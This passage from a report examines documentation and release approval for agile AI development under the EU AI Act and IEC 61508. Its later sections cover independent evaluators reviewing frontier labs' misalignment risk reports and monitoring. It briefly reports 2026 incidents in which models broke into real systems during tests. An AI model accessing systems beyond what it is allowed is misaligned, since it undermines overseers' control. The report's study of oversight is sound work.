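*A Systematic Literature Review on Application of Agile Software Development Process Models* (Maqsood, Choma and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter position, concluding from 72 studies that a team must complete its requirements and planning before the project starts, and can then build the rest in increments or iterations. The most common concern was traceability, which 35 of the studies discussed, compared with 20 for requirements and ten for testing.

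Although the review itself is more recent, it includes no study later than 2020, so its evidence predates most current AI products. Some of the studies were also weak. Two reviewers scored a sample of ten, and the average for rigour was 1.4 out of 3. One of the ten scored zero for relevance. The reviewers' close agreement shows only that they recognised the same weaknesses.

Complete requirements are also hard to reconcile with the survey, or with studies in the Aalborg review (by Tordrup Heeager and Nielsen) in which safety requirements changed during development. A more realistic aim is to settle the system's purpose, intended users, worst possible harms and test pass marks before work starts, then let the features and the list of hazards grow.

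The EU AI Act is broadly compatible with this. Law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current text. Article 9 describes risk management for high-risk systems as "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, so the provider need not have a complete list of hazards at the start. But tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". If the X-ray team saw seven failures in 1,000 and then chose a limit of eight, the pass would be meaningless. A team that keeps its limits in policy-as-code has a dated record of whether it set them before seeing the results.

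### Annex IV, item by item

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service. Annex IV lists the minimum contents in nine points. The table compares these with what an ordinary Scrum team with good version control would have at the end of a sprint. The last three columns are this report's judgement, because the Act does not sort the contents this way.

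| Annex IV item | A sprint already produces | Extra work | Hard or impossible to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended purpose, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions | Version history | A precise statement of purpose and conditions of use | – |
| 1(b) Interaction with outside hardware, software and AI systems | Interface code | A description of each connection | – |
| 1(c) Software versions and update requirements | List of software components | Update requirements | – |
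| 1(d), (e) Forms in which the provider supplies the system; hardware it runs on | Build and installation files | Short descriptions | – |
| 1(f) Photographs or drawings, if the system is part of a product | – | Pictures of the outside, markings and layout | – |
| 1(g), (h) User interface; instructions for use | Working screens, parts of a user guide | Complete instructions | – |
| 2(a) Development steps, including outside models and tools | Backlog and code history | An account of how the team used or changed them | Informal experiments |
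| 2(b) Design logic, reasons, assumptions and trade-offs | Code, a few backlog notes | A written explanation | Reasons and rejected alternatives |
| 2(c) Architecture and computing resources used | Code structure | A description of how the parts fit together | Computing use that nobody logged |
| 2(d) Training data: origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Data-cleaning scripts | A datasheet | Who labelled the data, and why the team left some out |
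| 2(e) Human oversight | – | An assessment of what users need | – |
| 2(f) Predetermined changes | Ideas in the backlog | A plan with limits and tests | A plan that predates the first assessment |
| 2(g) Test methods, data, metrics, logs and reports | Automated test logs | Signatures, tests for discriminatory effects | Original logs and dates |
| 2(h) Cybersecurity | Security settings and scans | A description of the measures | – |
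| 3 Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms | Overall test scores | Scores for each group, hazard analysis | – |
| 4 Why the metrics suit the system | – | A short argument | Evidence that the choice came before the results |
| 5 Risk management system | Safety backlog, if the team has one | A description of the whole process | Reasons for accepting early risks |
| 6 Relevant changes over the lifecycle | Code history, release notes | A readable selection | Reasons for the changes |
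| 7 Standards applied | – | A list, or a detailed description of other solutions | – |
| 8 EU declaration of conformity | – | The declaration | – |
| 9 Monitoring after release | Live monitors, if the team has built them | A monitoring plan | – |

Most of the first point needs little more than tidying up. The most extra work comes where somebody has to make a judgement, such as what a radiologist needs to know to override the software. A team can do that work late, but may then find a problem that is expensive to fix.

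The entries in the last column are more troublesome. Suppose the X-ray team removes 1,100 images of patients with pacemakers from its training data. Two years later, the code history shows the date, the developer's name and the line that removed the images, but not the reason. The developer has left, so anyone who now writes an explanation for item 2(d) has to guess.

A short note in the backlog would have been enough: "Removed pacemaker images because the labelling tool mistakes the wires for the edge of the lung. We assume, but have not tested, that the model will work equally well on these patients." A radiologist who read this at the sprint review would probably object, because fitting a pacemaker can itself cause a collapsed lung. The team would then have identified a hazard as well as completed part of the Annex IV documentation.

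If the team has kept the old model and the test images, it can repeat a test after release and may get exactly the same result. But the new log cannot prove that anybody knew the result before release. Annex IV also requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. A pipeline can produce a report every fortnight, but people who have to sign 26 reports a year can easily start signing them without reading them.

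For item 2(a), the team may depend on another company for information. Khan and Saeed worried that developers would have no contractual way to get documents about an underlying model. Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs. Companies that fail to do so can now be fined. The agreement must still be specific enough to be useful, and a supplier can't provide records of how it chose its data if it never kept them.

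A Scrum team can use its definition of done to collect much of the information that is easily lost. Any item that changes the model or its data would need a note giving the reason for the change, the assumptions behind it and the main alternative. Some researchers in the Aalborg review suggest treating documents like source code, so that the team updates both together and runs automated checks on both.

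Writing documentation takes time out of a sprint. Tordrup Heeager and Nielsen describe a medical-device team that made too little progress in iterations shorter than six weeks because of the documentation. In iterations much longer than eight weeks, the team risked losing focus. Those figures come from a 2009 report, and better tools would probably allow shorter iterations now. Other teams kept short iterations for development and used longer ones for validation.

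### Which documents a team can reuse or generate

In *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the paperwork under the safety standard that SafeScrum follows. They cite an estimate that documents had sometimes consumed up to half of a project's resources. They sorted the standard's 31 example software documents by how a team could produce each one for a new version of a certified product.

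| Source of the document | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse with small changes | 17 | Architecture description, test specifications, safety plan, user instructions |
| Generate with tools | 9 | Safety requirements, source code listing, most test reports |
| Write anew | 4 | Safety validation report, change request, change impact analysis, log of changes |
| Combine with the test reports | 1 | Code review report |

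These numbers follow the paper's document-by-document list. Its summary gives different totals, with 16 reusable, nine generated and five new documents, but it counts two documents twice and omits three. Either way, a team has to write only four or five of the 31 documents from scratch. The paper also suggests merging 12 of the documents into four.

The saving applies mainly to later versions. Somebody has to write the architecture description before anyone can reuse it, and a tool that generates reports takes time to set up. The sorting depends on the judgement of the paper's five authors, who had not yet tried the approach in industry.

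Their result is still useful because a developer has to think about the particular change to write the four new documents that remain. These record what somebody asked to change, what the change could affect, what the team did and whether the result is safe. The reusable documents are more likely to become wrong without anyone noticing. If the team copies last year's safety plan without rereading it, the plan may describe a scanner that the hospital has since thrown away.

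None of the 31 documents on the list describes training data, which is a large gap for AI systems. Several of the documents, such as the design specification for each software module, have no real counterpart inside a trained model. The X-ray team could save effort on the conventional software around its model but would need to add a datasheet and update it with every retraining.

Approving documents can also slow a team down more than writing them. IEC 61508 requires formal review and approval of documents, and Myklebust and colleagues expect this to delay Scrum if it happens in every sprint. They propose moving many documents outside the sprints and agreeing with the assessor in advance which sprints need formal approval. This seems sensible for a user manual, but less so for a record of why a developer added a data filter, because the developer may have forgotten the reasons by the next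 approval.

### Keeping documents current after release

Article 11 also requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date, but sets no deadline for updates. The safest reading for an agile team is that each new version and its updated documents should be released together. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy, so retraining can make a document that customers rely on out of date. A radiologist who reads last year's accuracy figure may trust the new model too much or too little.

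The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. A team that released every fortnight would produce 260 versions in that time. Article 18 does not mention earlier editions of the documentation, but an investigator would need the edition that matched the version in use when a patient was harmed. The team can provide it with little effort by storing a copy of the documents with every release.

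The minimum period for keeping the system's automatic logs is much shorter, at six months, though the provider must also consider what is appropriate to the system's purpose. Six months looks too short for a medical product. Suppose a hospital notices in October that the X-ray software ranked several collapsed lungs too low in January. The team could still have a complete description of the January model but have deleted the logs that showed what it did.

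Teams should also feed what they learn after release back into the hazard analysis. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from this monitoring, so if the X-ray team received a report that doctors were sending patients home because of the "probably normal" label, it would have to reconsider the risk and, if necessary, the design.

### The new dates and the simplified form

Most companies do not have to meet these documentation duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

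- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws, such as medical devices.

The changes were made partly because technical standards were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. The delay also makes the documents longer. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a company can list the harmonised standards it applies, but if there are none to apply, it must describe its own solutions in detail.

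Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, and "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown that category, may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. To do so, they must use a form that the European Commission has to create, though the regulation sets no deadline for it. The outside bodies that assess conformity must accept the form. The regulation leaves the list in Annex IV unchanged, so a start-up may be able to write less about its training data but still has to know where the data came from.

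By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan in point 9. That is three months, or about six two-week sprints, before the first group of systems must comply. Companies that wait for the template will have little time to build the monitors it requires.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives a company a reason to release early and then leave the design alone, which is the opposite of agile development. It could even discourage a redesign that would make the system safer.

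Postponing the records is risky even with the later dates. The X-ray team's product would probably fall under the August 2028 date, but the team may be choosing the training images now. If it starts its documentation in the spring of 2028, it can still describe the user interface and draw the architecture, but it will have lost the reasons for decisions made in 2026.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

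In one well-known case, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until mid-April, about three weeks later. A model card is a short account of a model's uses, limits and test results. Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental.

The label did not help people who were already using the model and could not look up its safety results. Google may well have finished the tests before release and been slow to write them up, but outsiders had no way to tell. A log written after the event has the same weakness. Annex IV would not have prevented the delay, because it applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models as such. Article 11 would not allow a high-risk system to be put on the market before its documentation was written.

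Documentation has since been more timely in at least some cases. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025, and Anthropic has kept publishing safety reports on time despite its rapid releases. Developers can therefore release models quickly and still document them on time. But a card published on launch day is still too late for outsiders who might have wanted to question the launch.

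### Whether documents make a system safer

Myklebust and colleagues believe that much of the documentation produced under safety standards serves only to prove, to a certifier or in court, that a company followed the rules. They also observed that how much documentation an assessor asks for can depend on how much the assessor trusts the manufacturer. If so, some of the documentation exists to reassure the assessor and does little for the people the system might harm. They wanted to make agile methods easier to certify, which may have made them quicker to see paperwork as waste. But their team included an assessor, and critics of "paper safety" make a similar complaint.

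Proof of conformance can still protect people indirectly, because an assessor who asks for a signed test report may discover that nobody ran the test. Trust is a poor substitute for that proof. Myklebust and colleagues point out that an international standard for certification bodies lists familiarity as a threat to sound auditing.

Documents are more directly useful once the people who made the decisions have left. According to Tordrup Heeager and Nielsen, safety-critical products can stay in use for up to 30 years, and outside companies may maintain them. AI models rarely last that long, but the data and assumptions behind them can pass from one version to the next.

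There is little evidence of how large these benefits are. Tordrup Heeager and Nielsen call for researchers to measure the value of quality assurance and find out how much documentation is enough. One way would be to give two groups of engineers the same change to make, show only one group the recorded reasons for the original design, and count the hazards each group missed.

Until somebody does this, the case for documentation is strongest where a record could change what a person does. The note about pacemakers could lead to a new test, and a change impact analysis could stop a developer from deleting a safeguard. A second copy of the declaration of conformity is unlikely to do either. Kelts and Sharma's call for more documentation and a general preference for less are therefore both too broad. An agile team could reasonably generate its code listings, reuse its manuals and spend the time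 saved recording why it made each decision about the model and its data.

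## Who can stop a release

Complete documentation protects patients only if somebody can read it and refuse the release. For the X-ray software, that could be the manufacturer's safety director, an outside assessor or the hospital. Scrum doesn't define a role for any of them, so an organisation has to decide who has this authority and how independent of the team they should be.

### What a sprint review decides

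Suppose the X-ray team retrains its model, removes the rule that marked every bedside image urgent, and shows radiologists the result at a sprint review. The urgent list is a dozen images shorter each night, and everyone at the review is pleased. The team could easily mistake that reaction for permission to release.

But the radiologists have only judged whether the new queue is useful. Nobody has asked them whether they can tolerate a model that ranked one of 500 collapsed lungs too low in testing, and many won't have seen that figure. The product owner may have seen it, but their job is to put the most valuable work first, and a delay counts against them. The developers decided the item was finished, using a definition of done they may have written themselves.

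A safety approval covers one version of the software and one stated use. Before giving it, the approver reads the changed lines of the safety case and the list of open hazards. By approving, they accept the remaining risk in their own name. They can refuse without the product owner's consent, or attach conditions, such as keeping the old rule at night for the first month. Comments from the sprint review help the approver, because radiologists who use the queue every day may notice hazards that a specialist would miss.

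### How independent an assessor must be

Part 1 of IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, after which the assessor recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. How independent the assessor must be from the developers depends on the safety integrity level, which ranges from 1 to 4 and rises with the amount of risk the system has to remove.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
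|---|---|
| 1 | A separate person |
| 2 | A separate person or a separate department |
| 3 | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation |

A separate person can be a colleague who took no part in the work and is not responsible for it. A separate organisation needs its own management and resources. At levels 2 and 3, the more independent of the two options is more appropriate if the developers have little experience of similar designs, or if the design or technology is unusually complex or new. Many AI systems would meet at least one of these conditions, so their developers should usually expect to need the more independent assessor.

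An assessor may still follow every sprint. The standard allows assessment after each phase or after several phases together, as long as an assessment takes place before the system can expose anyone to its hazards.

An assessor becomes less independent when they start to help with the design. They can tell a developer whether a test on 500 images would be acceptable evidence, but if they suggest how to rearrange the queue, they will be judging their own idea. The assessor should also keep a separate list of unresolved findings, because a product owner could keep postponing findings in the team's backlog indefinitely.

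SafeScrum uses one assessor to advise and another to certify. This can satisfy IEC 61508, which requires assessors to be independent of the developers but not of each other. But if both assessors work for the same organisation, the second may hesitate to reject a product whose developers a colleague has encouraged for a year. Financial auditing has a similar problem, and US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years. An assessor who attends 26 sprint reviews a year might need to be replaced sooner.

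### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

IEC 61508 covers the assessor in much more detail than the managers and directors who receive the assessor's findings. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more on these managers and directors. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models that could cause harm on a very large scale.

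Measure 8.1 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for such risks and to describe the allocation in its published or internal safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.1 is the part of this commitment that most needs clarification. The last two columns of the table below apply Measure 8.1 to a company with agile teams.

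| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it | Can it sit inside the team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or product, who delegates some of it to product owners | Partly |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners to manage risk and checking that they do | A chief risk officer, with safety specialists who join the sprints | The specialists can, but the officer cannot |
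| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | No |
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A risk committee of the board | No |

Ownership belongs close to the work because the people who create a risk can do the most to reduce it. The arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient places the chief risk officer outside product development and bars the officer from also running research or products. A safety expert within a Scrum team, or the "ethics owner" that Kelts and Sharma proposed, would therefore provide support but not assurance, since they would be reporting on work they had helped to do.

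Measure 8.1 does not specify which of the four can halt a release. Another part of the Code commits companies to proceeding only if they have judged the risk acceptable, but an executive who also has a launch date to meet could make that judgement. One sensible solution would be to let the chief risk officer pause any release and let only the board committee overrule the pause. A product manager who wanted to go ahead would then have to persuade people who don't depend on the launch.

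The Code does not cover the X-ray team, whose model has a single purpose. A twelve-person start-up that used the same structure would probably have to get its assurance from outside the company, because none of its employees would be independent enough of the product.

### Human oversight as backlog work

The board's oversight of risk is easily confused with human oversight, which in the EU AI Act means that people can supervise a high-risk system while it is running. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

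A radiologist who moves a misplaced image to the top of the queue is exercising human oversight. That may save one patient, but it doesn't tell the radiologist whether the model makes the same mistake in one case in 50 or one in 5,000. Human oversight is therefore no substitute for approving the release. Unlike approval, though, most of it is ordinary product work that a team can put in its backlog and test:

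| What the radiologist must be able to do | Backlog item | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | Show a warning on images unlike those in the training data | Given a child's X-ray, when a radiologist opens it, then the warning appears. |
| Avoid relying on it too much | Redesign the queue so that low-ranked images remain visible | Given a simulated night shift with 20 urgent images deliberately ranked low, when radiologists work through the queue, then they find at least 18 within four hours. |
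| Override it | Let a radiologist move any image to the top | Given an image that a radiologist has moved, when the model next sorts the queue, then the image stays at the top. |
| Stop it | Add an off switch | Given a running system, when the duty radiologist switches it off, then the queue returns to order of arrival within ten seconds and loses no images. |

A pipeline can run three of these tests with every release. The simulated night shift needs real radiologists, so the team might repeat it twice a year and after any major change to the screen. The simulation could reveal problems that the automated tests would miss, such as junior doctors thinking they need permission to use a working off switch.

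Sprint reviews suit this work because the people who will supervise the system already attend them. The team should also send records of overrides to whoever approves releases. If radiologists overrode the system on two images a week before an update and nine a week after it, the approver would have a reason to reconsider the approval.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Evaluators such as METR are currently the closest thing to independent assessors for the most capable models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report resembles a safety case, with eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The section also includes Claude's review of the argument, but because Claude is Anthropic's own model, this review would be very unlikely to count as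 independent under IEC 61508.

Three METR researchers examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

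The reviewers could not confirm that the models were free of serious misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument based on a model's limited abilities has to be renewed as models improve. The review appeared more than three months after the date the risk assessment applied to. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then, so the review came too late to stop that release, even if METR had had the power to.

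The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report and also accepted its conclusion, that the risk was very low, but not its evidence. METR (2026) found that a staff survey about automating research had too small a sample and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

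In a formal safety assessment, an assessor who thinks a system is probably safe can still reject an inadequate safety case and make the company improve it before release. METR, by contrast, publishes its opinion on both the risk and the evidence, and the company decides what to do next.

### Embedded evaluators and the December deadline

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

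An early result of closer access appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that judgement, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

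Other companies are due to bring in outsiders soon. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on its first deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
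- **By 31 January 2027**, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This responds directly to the kind of incident that several of the companies had in 2026.

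The arrangement roughly follows Measure 8.1, with an internal team for monitoring, an auditor for assurance and a board committee for oversight. However, the companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the listed commitments lets an auditor hold back a release. A company could keep all of these commitments and still launch a model during its audit.

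### Knowledge and independence

Agile teams complain that separate approvers cause delay and don't know enough about the product. The delay depends largely on how many releases need a fresh decision. Suppose a team releases 26 times a year and each approval takes three weeks. If every release needed one, the reviews would take 78 weeks in total. But perhaps 20 of the releases only fix screens, four retrain the model within limits that the approver has already accepted, and two add a new use. Only those two need full reviews, which would take six weeks in total. The approver should also check a sample of the other 24, because a team in a hurry has a reason to classify its changes as routine.

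The more serious complaint is that outside evaluators know too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model would have missed recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and many risks depend on the monitoring and procedures around it. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see these. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests support its argument.

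Critics reply that evaluators who work inside a company will not stay independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that they have close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but the comparison is weak on the most important point here, because a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

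Money raises a similar problem. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates, yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture as a whole could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the loss might hurt Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, much more.

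Published evidence would reduce the need to trust evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones only if they can see the evidence and methods behind a conclusion. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that investigators should therefore focus on producing better evidence. METR's redacted November assessment shows how hard it is for evaluators to have close access and also publish openly.

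No study has compared embedded and separate approvers on similar products, so the choice depends more on argument than on data. The objections to each are strongest when one person has to both evaluate the product and decide on its release. An embedded evaluator can follow the sprints, read internal records and talk to developers, then report to a decision-maker outside the product organisation. The decision-maker needs enough time and technical help to question the report, and should hear from developers who disagree with it.

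Even with the work split this way, somebody has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. A company could address this by publishing in advance which findings will pause a release and who can lift the pause. For the X-ray software, the hospital could put the same terms in its purchase contract, so that the manufacturer could not remove them on its own when a deadline approached.
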